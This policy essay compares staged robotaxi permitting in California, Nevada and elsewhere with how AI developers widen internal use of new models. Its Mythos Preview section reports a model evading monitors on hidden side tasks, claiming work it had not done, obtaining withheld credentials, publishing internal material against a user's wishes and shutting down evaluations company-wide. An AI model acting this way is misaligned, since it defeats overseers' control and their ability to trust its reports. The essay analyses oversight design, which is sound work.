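Tern's request shows how an official can separate the two needs. A deposit refunded at boarding would discourage no-shows just as well as the $3 fare, and Tern would earn nothing from the trips people took. If Tern rejected the deposit and still wanted the $3, that would suggest it wanted the fare for more than discouraging no-shows.

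A regulator should keep the ban on fares during a test, because it is easy to enforce and makes a company ask permission before it starts a business. The regulator must also limit the number of free trips or riders, because otherwise a company could provide a taxi service to a whole city under a testing permit.

### Internal AI use and the missing fare

A fare ban would not affect a developer's use of its own AI model, because nobody pays for that use. Dunlin, the fictional AI developer, gains training code and saves its researchers' time instead. Some developers do charge outsiders for research previews, however.

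The CPUC's idea of a business benefit fits this situation better than its ban on fares does. By that standard, Dunlin's use of the model in April clearly counts as compensated. But so do its safety tests in January, because the CPUC counted feedback as a benefit and Dunlin learns from its tests. A rule for internal use would have to distinguish what a developer learns about the model from the work the model does for the developer.

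One way to do this is to forbid the developer to keep the work a model produces during a test. In February, Dunlin's engineers wanted to see whether the model could fix real bugs. They could have let it work on a copy of the codebase, compared its fixes with those of human engineers, and deleted the copy. Dunlin would have learned most of what it wanted to know without coming to depend on the model. An auditor could check compliance in the company's software logs, much as an inspector checks for a receipt.

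A rule that engineers must throw away the code from a test could lead them to review it less carefully, so Dunlin could miss faults that only appear once people rely on the result. The rule would also waste useful work, and a developer racing its competitors would resent that more than a robotaxi company resents giving free rides for a few months. The rule therefore suits the first weeks of a test better than the whole test.

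Like the fare ban, it would also leave a risk of harm during the test itself. A free robotaxi can hit a pedestrian, and a model can misuse its access to a computer network while working on code that nobody will keep. Dunlin would still need limits on what the model can reach and how many copies run at once.

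## Moving from testing to paid robotaxi service in stages

California bans fares in robotaxi tests, so a company that wants to charge passengers must move from testing to deployment. It does this in stages and needs permits from both the DMV and the CPUC.

### California's seven permits

The DMV began with a single stage in September 2014, when companies could test only with a driver at the wheel. By early 2018, 50 companies had permits to do so. That April the DMV added permits for driverless testing and for deployment, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The CPUC's pilot and deployment programs add four more stages, for a total of seven.

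The table combines the California DMV's 2026 rules with the CPUC's (2024) guidance for applicants. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car does not pose an unreasonable risk. A passenger safety plan explains how a company will protect riders when there is no driver to help them.

| Permit | Safety driver | Fares | Strangers sharing a ride | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
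| DMV testing with a driver | Yes | No | Left to the CPUC | Tests under controlled conditions, trained drivers, safety case |
| DMV driverless testing | No | No | Left to the CPUC | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, safety case |
| DMV deployment | With or without | Yes, with a CPUC permit | Left to the CPUC | 50,000 miles under the matching testing permit, safety case |
| CPUC pilot with a driver | Yes | No | No | DMV testing permit and 30 days of driving under it |
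| CPUC driverless pilot | No | No | No | DMV driverless testing permit, 30 days of driving, passenger safety plan |
| CPUC deployment with a driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | DMV deployment permit and 30 days of driving under it |
| CPUC driverless deployment | No | Yes | Yes | DMV deployment permit, 30 days of driving, passenger safety plan, commissioners' vote |

The 30-day requirement is easy to meet. A company must attest that a car representative of its fleet has run on California roads for 30 days since the DMV issued the matching permit. One car is enough, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). At 100 miles a day, that car would cover 3,000 miles in that time.

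A company also doesn't have to offer free rides before it charges for rides. The CPUC lets a company without a pilot permit apply directly for paid service with a driver, and its checklist for paid driverless service does not include a pilot. A company could test with only its own staff on board, get its DMV deployment permit, wait 30 days and apply to charge the public. If the CPUC wants to learn from free public rides before it allows paid ones, it has to require them.

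The CPUC examines paid driverless service most closely. To offer it, a company files an advice letter, a formal request that anyone may protest within 20 days, and the commissioners vote on it. CPUC staff can convert a pilot with drivers into a paid service without a vote by the commissioners once the company meets the requirements.

### Waymo and Cruise, 2018 to 2023

Waymo and Cruise both reached the last stage in August 2023, but by different routes.

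| Stage | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| DMV driverless testing | October 2020 | October 2018 |
| Free driverless rides (CPUC) | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| First DMV deployment permit | September 2021, without a driver | September 2021, with a driver |
| Paid rides with a safety driver (CPUC) | February 2022 | February 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides (CPUC) | June 2022, at night in parts of San Francisco; August 2023, at all hours across the city | August 2023, at all hours across the city |

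Cruise at first charged for driverless rides only between 10 pm and 6 am and in limited areas. On December 12, 2022, Waymo applied to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It told the CPUC that the limits on Cruise's first service were irrelevant to its own application.

San Francisco's transportation agencies and its Office of Disability protested. They wanted the CPUC to keep Waymo's paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set increments. They said the public should have 30 days before each expansion to examine new data on whether the cars were ready. They also wanted companies to report unplanned stops, because driverless cars had been blocking traffic.

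The city admitted that most of the incidents it had recorded did not involve Waymo. It could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less, because companies had claimed confidentiality for much of their data. This weakened the case against Waymo in particular, but the gaps in the data were a further reason to collect better data before the vote.

CPUC staff decided that the city's filing did not qualify as a protest. The commission's procedures do not allow a protest to reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections, and the 2020 order had already set the requirements for a permit. Waymo made the same argument and added that the DMV was responsible for operating conditions and that cities could deal with traffic violations through ordinary enforcement. But police had no formal process for citing a company over a driverless car's moving violation until July 2026.

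The staff had a reasonable concern about fairness. Waymo had met the published requirements, and 38 groups and officials, including several disability organizations, had written in support. Companies cannot plan if an agency can add conditions whenever someone objects. But the requirements dated from 2020, and testing since then had revealed a problem with cars stopping in traffic. The staff treated that problem as outside the scope of the decision. Stages serve their purpose only if officials can use what they learn in one to decide on the next.

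The CPUC acknowledged the problem and promised to address it through further rulemaking. It said any new rules would apply to Waymo's permit, but it set no cap on the fleet in the meantime.

The commissioners approved both companies on August 10, 3 to 1. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted to wait until the companies had explained how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes. Police and fire officials had told the commission that week that the cars were "not ready for prime time". John Reynolds, who voted in favor, had been Cruise's legal counsel from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself, according to Mission Local (2023).

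Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out that Waymo and Cruise could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, so the vote mainly added fares. Each Waymo car was no more dangerous to pedestrians than before, but the cost of free rides no longer limited the number of cars. Six days after the vote, the SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning Department (2023) asked the CPUC to put Waymo's approval on hold, objecting that it had no limits on area, hours or fleet size. Waymo kept its permit, but Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars that October, after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

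### The DMV's 2026 rules

Three years later, the DMV gave San Francisco some of what it wanted. Rules adopted on April 28, 2026 require companies to report monthly on cars that become immobilized. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an area within two minutes when an emergency official closes it off.

The rules also set minimum distances for the first time. A robotaxi company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it can deploy driverless vehicles. It must drive those miles across the full range of conditions in which it is applying to operate. The minimum at each stage is 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 10,000 for vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph.

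Companies must now submit a safety case to the DMV. The manufacturer's own certificate of safety, described in CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), is no longer enough. The DMV will evaluate the safety case and may bring in outside experts, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must also give public notice and find that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

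The California DMV also dropped fees and public use from its definition of deployment. Deployment now means any operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside an authorized testing program.

A company testing without drivers must apply again if it wants to make any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
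- different days or hours
- fewer restrictions on the conditions in which the car may drive
- a new make or model of car

To apply, a company must have driven at least 25,000 miles with safety drivers. A company that has already deployed can drive the 25,000 miles with or without safety drivers, but it must also update its safety case.

These rules would have applied to part of the last request from Tern, the invented robotaxi company. Its move to a seven-day week would have required the 25,000 miles. But fleet size is not on the list, so Tern could have doubled its fleet just by registering the ten new cars with the DMV and paying a $70 fee.

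Cities also learn less about fleet size once a company moves from testing to deployment. A company must tell local authorities how many cars it plans to test without drivers. The California DMV's list of what a deployment notice to those authorities must contain includes the roads, dates and hours, but not the number of cars. The DMV can cut a fleet after an incident, but a company with a deployment permit does not need new evidence to go from 100 cars to 1,000.

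### What test miles can show

Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete California's 50,000-mile minimum in ten days. Whether 50,000 miles is enough depends on how rare a failure an official wants to rule out.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of R per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing a death is about e^(−Rn). An official who wants to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below R needs to see the car drive enough miles without causing a death that a car with rate R would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/R.

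*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND, used the US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles.

| Miles without a single such event | Time for 50 cars | What the record shows with 95% confidence |
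|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 days | The event happens less than once every 17,000 miles or so |
| 1.6 million | 11 months | The rate is no worse than the human rate of reported crashes |
| 3.9 million | 26 months | The rate is no worse than the human rate of reported injuries |
| 275 million | 153 years | The rate is no worse than the human rate of deaths |

The figures hold only if the cars have a perfect record and the software and roads stay the same. A single death would raise the last figure to about 435 million miles, and companies often update their software and expand into new cities.

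A test of 50,000 miles is still useful for finding common faults. A car that gets stuck every 500 miles would get stuck about 100 times, enough for the DMV to see a clear pattern. But the test can show almost nothing about the risk of deaths. Even a car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95 percent chance of completing it without killing anyone.

Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its own analysis found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is strong evidence on injuries, because the distance is about 70 times what a fleet with no injury crashes would have to drive to show that it was safe in this respect.

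The record is weaker evidence on deaths, because its 270 million miles fall just short of the 275 million needed and include a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. Waymo's car did not cause the crash, but the human rate also includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. An analyst who excludes such crashes from Waymo's record would have to exclude them from the human rate too.

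In August 2023 the CPUC had far less evidence. Waymo and Cruise had each announced their first million driverless miles early that year. Human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths over a million miles, so the absence of deaths was very little evidence of safety. On the day of the vote, Reynolds acknowledged in a statement from the CPUC (2023) that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. He voted yes because he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer.

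The DMV had issued deployment permits after the companies tested their cars and certified that they were satisfied with the results. CPUC staff had checked that Waymo's application was complete and that its passenger safety plan was reasonable. The approvals relied on these checks of the companies' preparation and on both agencies' power to suspend a permit if something went wrong. Neither measured how often the cars would kill someone.

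Demanding that measure first would have been a mistake. Fifty cars would have needed 153 years to produce it, and if robotaxis turn out to be safer than human drivers, the delay would have led to more deaths. Waymo could drive 270 million miles only because regulators let it build a large fleet.

But the same arithmetic is a good argument for limiting how fast a fleet grows. Suppose a robotaxi is ten times as deadly as a human driver and nobody knows it. Fifty of them, each driving 100 miles a day, would cause about one death every five years. Four thousand, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in 2026, would cause more than one a month. A regulator can accept a lot of uncertainty about 50 cars, but should want several million miles of injury data before it allows thousands. San Francisco's request that fleets expand in set increments would have given the CPUC a chance to check that data as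 they grew.

### Zoox's federal exemption

NHTSA's two-year exemption allowing Zoox to charge fares, effective July 31, 2026, includes a form of staging. It caps Zoox at 2,500 vehicles a year, which will probably not limit the company for some time, since its fleet numbered 105 when the exemption took effect.

The more important limit comes from documents called Operational Authorizations, which set the terms on which Zoox may run its cars. NHTSA (2026) says these "may update and expand" as Zoox's driving system matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that a company can start commercial service at once under a first authorization and ask for a wider one later. NHTSA can therefore review Zoox's progress several times during the two years, without deciding everything at the start or writing a new exemption for each change.

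Zoox also has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, base its remote operators in the United States, and publish maps of where its cars run. Publishing the maps is a clear improvement on the 2025 demonstration, when NHTSA kept them confidential. The agency also issued a rule that lets it apply such exemptions to vehicles built before the exemption began, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The rule could let a company turn its test fleet into a commercial one.

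NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption because it found the car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. It considered Zoox's petition and the company's answers to its questions, and it invited public comments until April 10 (NHTSA, 2026). It partly waived eight standards, which largely cover the kinds of equipment its inspectors had questioned in 2024.

The finding was thus mainly about the vehicle and deferred much of the question of how well the software drives. In an interview published by Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant car, but that "we still want to make sure" the driving system operates appropriately. He expected the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration. Until then, the agency depends on the reports, the authorizations and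 its power to withdraw the exemption.

The protection the authorizations give depends on what NHTSA demands before widening one. It could require a set number of miles and a maximum rate of stoppages or injuries. If it instead accepts a general account of how the technology has matured, Zoox could expand as gradually and as easily as Tern did.

Zoox still needed state deployment permits to charge for rides in California, as Tolomia (2026) notes in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. The DMV requires proof of a federal exemption before it approves a car that lacks required controls, so Zoox could not have finished the state process first. The two reviews overlap very little. NHTSA compared Zoox's equipment with that of an ordinary car, while the DMV will look at test miles and a safety case for the whole system.

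### Arizona and Texas

Arizona has no separate permit for testing. Under a 2018 executive order, which the legislature turned into law in 2021, a company that wants to run driverless cars must send the state a statement that the cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic laws, and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails. The company can then test or carry passengers without having to show a minimum number of miles.

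Waymo set its own stages in Arizona. It began charging riders near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a trained person at the wheel, and opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020. California did not let it charge for driverless rides until almost three years later. Arizona's approach let Waymo gain valuable experience early, and Waymo used that freedom carefully.

Uber had the same freedom before its fatal crash in Tempe. When a state lets companies set their own stages, the public's safety depends on which companies choose to operate there. Officials also have no earlier application to compare with a company's later activity, so they may not notice that a test has expanded beyond its original plan.

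Texas required even less at first. Its 2017 law let driverless cars use public roads if they were registered, insured, fitted with a data recorder and able to follow traffic laws. Companies needed no state permit, and cities could not impose their own rules.

On June 20, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless cars commercially. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin two days later, before the law took effect, although a group of state legislators had asked it to wait.

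Tesla's launch in Texas looked like a test in most respects. The company used a small number of cars in a limited area, invited the riders, and put an employee in the front passenger seat. But it also charged each rider $4.20, which the California DMV would have forbidden in a test car. Texas didn't require anyone to decide whether the service was a test. In January 2026, Tesla began removing the employees from some cars, again on its own judgment.

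The authorization requirement took effect in 2026, after the department wrote its rules. A company now has to declare that its cars can follow traffic laws and reach a safe stop after a failure, and must provide a plan for first responders. The department can suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public. This makes it easier for Texas officials to stop a bad service, but the law gives them less help in deciding when a company is ready, because it doesn't separate testing from deployment or require a company to prove itself with a driver first.

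### Nevada's jump from ten cars to 5,000

Nevada does require approval for commercial service, and in the summer of 2026 it gave Tesla two very different limits. In June, Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. An interim order on July 27 allowed ten, with human supervision, on roads around the Strip with speed limits up to 45 mph. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported the interim order on August 19 as the state's answer.

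The next day, the state's commissioners unanimously approved all 5,000. Tesla may run up to that number during the first 12 months of its permit (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). Waymo and a third company, Aviari Services, may each run up to 1,000.

Before carrying anyone under these approvals, the companies must show proof of vehicle inspections and insurance, submit their rates and give first responders a 24-hour contact. They need further approval to change their area or operating conditions, and separate permission to serve the airport. They must also start service within 120 days of receiving their permits, presumably so that companies don't hold permits they aren't using. This is an odd deadline for a safety regulator to set, because it gives a company that finds a fault on day 110 a reason to launch anyway.

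None of the conditions the authority announced depends on how Tesla's first ten cars performed, and those cars could not have provided much evidence. If all ten had driven 100 miles a day from July 27 to August 20, they would have covered 24,000 miles, less than half of what California requires before a company may even test without a driver. A fleet of 5,000 cars averaging the same daily mileage would cover 24,000 miles in a little over an hour.

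Tesla may take years to build a fleet of that size in Las Vegas, and the authority can still act if the cars cause trouble. But Tesla does not need further approval to reach 50 cars, or even 500. Ten cars would have been a sensible first stage if the next limit had been 50 or 100, with a review of the injury and stoppage data before each increase.

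## Approving an AI model for wider use inside its developer

Tesla had to ask Nevada before it could run 5,000 cars in Las Vegas, even if the state agreed quickly. An AI developer can let more of its staff use a new model, or have the model do more for them, without anyone else's permission. Outsiders usually learn about that decision weeks later, if the company publishes it at all.

### From snapshot to everyday tool

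A few researchers first test a new model as a snapshot, a copy that engineers save during training. Other employees then use the model for help with their code, and later as an agent that carries out whole tasks by itself and may have access to codebases and training runs. Eventually the company plans its work around the model and would struggle without it.

Anthropic took years to move from coding help to agents. Its *When AI builds itself* recounts that from 2023 to 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Agents that could write and edit entire files followed in 2025 and 2026. To copy a snippet, staff had to look at it and decide where it went, so they checked the chatbot's work without being told to. An agent can edit files without a person looking at each change. Because staff already have agent tools, the company can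 now connect a new model snapshot to them and move from a handful of testers to agents across the company in a day.

### GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI

OpenAI tested GPT-4 and used it internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023, according to Delaney and colleagues. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. These are ordinary business tasks, so for at least part of that time the company was relying on a model it was still testing. It did not announce when this use began or who approved it.

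The lack of a decision probably did little harm, because GPT-4 mostly answered questions and could not do much unless a person acted on its answers. The time before release has since shortened. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, the company kept the first usable version out of its agent tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group.

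Specialists in security, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and interpretability (studying what happens inside them) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model could evade safeguards or would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also ran it on a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block, and staff got access on February 24, 2026.

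The review could have stopped the model from reaching the agent tools, because the block stayed in place until somebody decided to remove it. But Anthropic doesn't describe any result the model had to achieve, and calls the exercise "a coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. The leaders who reviewed the recommendation also led research that stood to benefit from the model.

The team found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and the model refused to help steal its weights. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't done. The team recommended approving the model for wider internal use.

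After staff began using the model, early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version published internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, the model shut down all similar evaluations across the company. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. It believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means. It admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

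In a later analysis, Anthropic gave three reasons why the review missed this behavior. Long working sessions are difficult to imitate, a small group cannot reproduce everything a whole company will ask of a model, and the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

A longer review would have helped only up to a point. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. By the same arithmetic as for robotaxi deaths, reviewers would need to examine about three million sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing behavior that occurs once in a million. They can design tests to provoke rare behavior sooner, but only behavior they have thought of. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent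 of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests.

A developer can still limit the damage that remaining faults do in real use. Anthropic went from a small testing group to widespread use in one step. In between, it could have had perhaps 50 engineers use the model for a few weeks, in long sessions on work that was easy to undo, without giving it access to shared systems. The model could then have shut down only a few people's evaluations instead of everyone's.

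### Where no decision was recorded

Anthropic has published more about its internal use of Mythos Preview than OpenAI did about GPT-4, so readers can see which steps involved a decision.

| Step | What happened | Decision that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | A small group used the first usable snapshot | Restrict access for 24 hours |
| Agent tools | Staff could use the model widely from February 24 | Lift the block after research leaders' review |
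| New versions | Anthropic changed the training several times and staff got later snapshots | None specific to internal use |
| More freedom | Staff gave the model more access than earlier models and checked on it less | None |
| Reliance | Staff came to use it broadly in their work | None |
| Partners | Anthropic announced a limited release on April 7 | Release to selected partners only |

In Anthropic's published account, one approval covered six weeks in which the model, its access and its importance to the company all changed, though managers may have made other decisions that Anthropic did not publish. The later versions behaved better because Anthropic had changed the training in response to the incidents. But they could have behaved worse, and the February review would not have shown it.

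The public had even less information. The most capable model in Anthropic's February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so outsiders could not have learned from the report that staff were about to start using a much stronger one.

Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment. The report also disclosed a stronger model called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was already using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to the Chinese portal Ifeng's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). The April announcement of Mythos Preview prompted Anthropic to publish an account of that model's internal use,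 but only the company's periodic risk reports could prompt one for Model 2.

In August, Anthropic also disclosed that it did not expect to deploy another internal model, Model 1, widely even among its own staff, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes. The company can evidently limit internal use when it sees a reason to. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it also disclosed an instance of agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions. Careful approval gives little protection if staff can then run the model outside the controls the reviewers assumed.

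### How much work the models do

Nobody is likely to record when a company comes to depend on AI models, but figures on its code give a rough idea of how dependent it has become. AI models write 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier.

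Research had sped up much less than coding. The August report, as quoted by 凤凰网, put the gain from AI assistance at less than double. On a set of real research tasks from Anthropic, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the company's human researchers. Much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try and judging whether it worked, so writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times faster.

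Google DeepMind has published a more useful figure, the share of code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to. In October 2026 it was about 88 percent, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Roughly one change in eight needed no such help. This figure is the closest equivalent for code to how often a robotaxi's safety driver takes over, which regulators want to know. A company has more protection if a model writes 95 percent of its code and engineers review all of it than if the model writes half and nobody reviews it.

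Such figures go out of date quickly. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, which it then described as compressing two years of progress into one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by the end of November the company had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic had revised the threshold in between, so the two statements are not fully comparable.

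### What company frameworks require before use widens

The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in what each company must show before it lets more of its staff use a model or allows more uses of it.

Anthropic's review comes closest to a fixed step before internal use, but the company has not published a standard that a model must meet to pass. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in April, required regular risk reports. It also required a published discussion when the company released a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, but not when it only widened a model's internal use. Anthropic lists version 3.4 of the policy as current since July 8, the fifth version since late February. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it means the company can change the rules it applies to itself.

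OpenAI's safeguards for internal use depend on how capable the model is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked developers what safety testing they require before broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered that its Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or is forecast to reach, "Critical" capability, whether or not the company releases it. It said it had no such models at the time, and it named no requirement for internal use of less capable ones. OpenAI has since rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Under the policy it described, OpenAI should now be applying the extra safeguards to both models inside the company.

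When Google DeepMind introduced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it said it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach a critical level of ability in AI research. Neither of the others promises as much before use widens. Which deployments this covers depends on what counts as "large-scale", and the words "extensively internally" in state law raise the same problem.

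The model at Dunlin, the fictional AI developer, barely changes between January, when it undergoes safety tests, and April, when it works on its successor. A rule like OpenAI's would therefore require nothing in April that it had not required in January. A review like Anthropic's would take place once, before the engineers started fixing bugs in February. Only a rule like Google DeepMind's could make Dunlin stop and justify the wider use, if its managers noticed that the deployment had become large-scale.

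Companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute about internal deployment varied widely. One reported no formal risk management requirements for it, while another said it puts the same effort into internal and external deployments. Some said they restrict access to versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, or keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days. These are self-reports that outsiders cannot easily check.

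### Government testing before release

Government testers examine some models before release but do not necessarily have a say over internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organizations, to test for cyber, weapons, loss-of-control and manipulation risks. It considered their results in its overall risk assessment. In describing the 24-hour review, however, Anthropic mentions only its own teams and managers.

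The presidential order of June 2026 has the same limitation. Its voluntary 30-day window comes before a launch, so a company can use a model internally for months before the window opens. For a model like Model 2, with no planned launch, the window might never open. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should go further and require testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mandatory testing would still come too late for internal use if the law tied it to release.

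Some external safety testing is completed before a model is broadly deployed inside its developer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies when they completed these tests. One answered before broad internal deployment and another answered after. A third had completed only the tests for cyberattack skills, awareness of being tested, and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) beforehand. At least one company therefore found it practical to finish external tests first, which weakens the argument that such tests would delay internal work too much.

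### Apollo Research's recommendations

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues, proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before using them internally. It also recommended giving staff different levels of access according to need, possibly with security clearances. A dedicated team would supervise internal deployment day to day, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about it.

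Anthropic's review partly follows the advice on testing, but the advice on transparency would change more. Under it, a company would write a system card before internal deployment and share it with relevant government agencies and cleared employees. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a system card by February 24 instead of April 7. Officials could not have vetoed the deployment, but they could have asked why the tests included so few long sessions.

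The report also asks companies to plan with governments for emergencies that the other safeguards fail to prevent. It addresses its recommendations to companies and suggests that governments could offer them access to energy and better security in return for information. Such an offer might persuade a developer to share more, but it would also give officials a reason not to offend the company, since they could lose its cooperation.

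The oversight board's members would work for the same company as the researchers waiting for the model. They could still help a lot by recording each decision and the evidence for it. Most of the steps Mythos Preview went through have no such public record.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators and a waiting period

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

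Under a proposal described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law and has begun working with such evaluators.

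Evaluators who sit with a company's engineers could notice steps that the company does not record, such as an agent gaining access to the training code without a manager's signature. But noticing a change doesn't give evaluators the power to stop it, and Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement if it became inconvenient. A law would need to let evaluators report directly to a regulator that can act.

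Amodei also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security work.

Suppose Dunlin finishes training its model on January 15. A 14-day wait would end on January 29, before the engineers asked to use the model on bugs. A 60-day wait would end on March 16 and a 90-day wait on April 15, so only the 90-day wait would still be delaying the model's work on its successor in early April.

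A 90-day wait would not by itself make the model safer, because Dunlin could leave the model idle and learn nothing. California's 30-day driving requirement for robotaxis has the same weakness, because nobody has to show how the car performed. The wait would be far more useful if engineers spent it using the model, under monitoring, for work that does not feed into the next model. They would then have to report any incidents before getting permission to use it more widely. This would provide the long sessions that Anthropic's 24-hour review lacked.

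A rule would also have to specify when the waiting period begins. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but its staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview while training continued. Unless the rule covers early versions, a company could use one to help develop the next model and begin the waiting period only when it declared the current model complete. The exemption for safety work also needs limits, because a tool that helps engineers find faults in training code can also help them train a stronger model.

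Congress has not yet passed anything like this. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The White House could still resist a bill.

### Lost speed, secrecy and incumbents

Developers' most obvious objection is the lost research time. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if only one company waited 90 days, it could lose its lead. This probably explains much of the gap between the 14 days Anthropic chose and the 60 to 90 that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends for everyone. A legal requirement would remove most of the disadvantage among American companies, but not the disadvantage relative to China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts China six to twelve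 months behind at most.

The loss is smaller than the length of the wait suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they lose about 18 days of work at the old pace during a 90-day wait. If it would double their speed, they lose the full 90. The loss is therefore small when the new model is a modest improvement and large when progress is about to accelerate sharply, which is also when reviewers most need the extra time.

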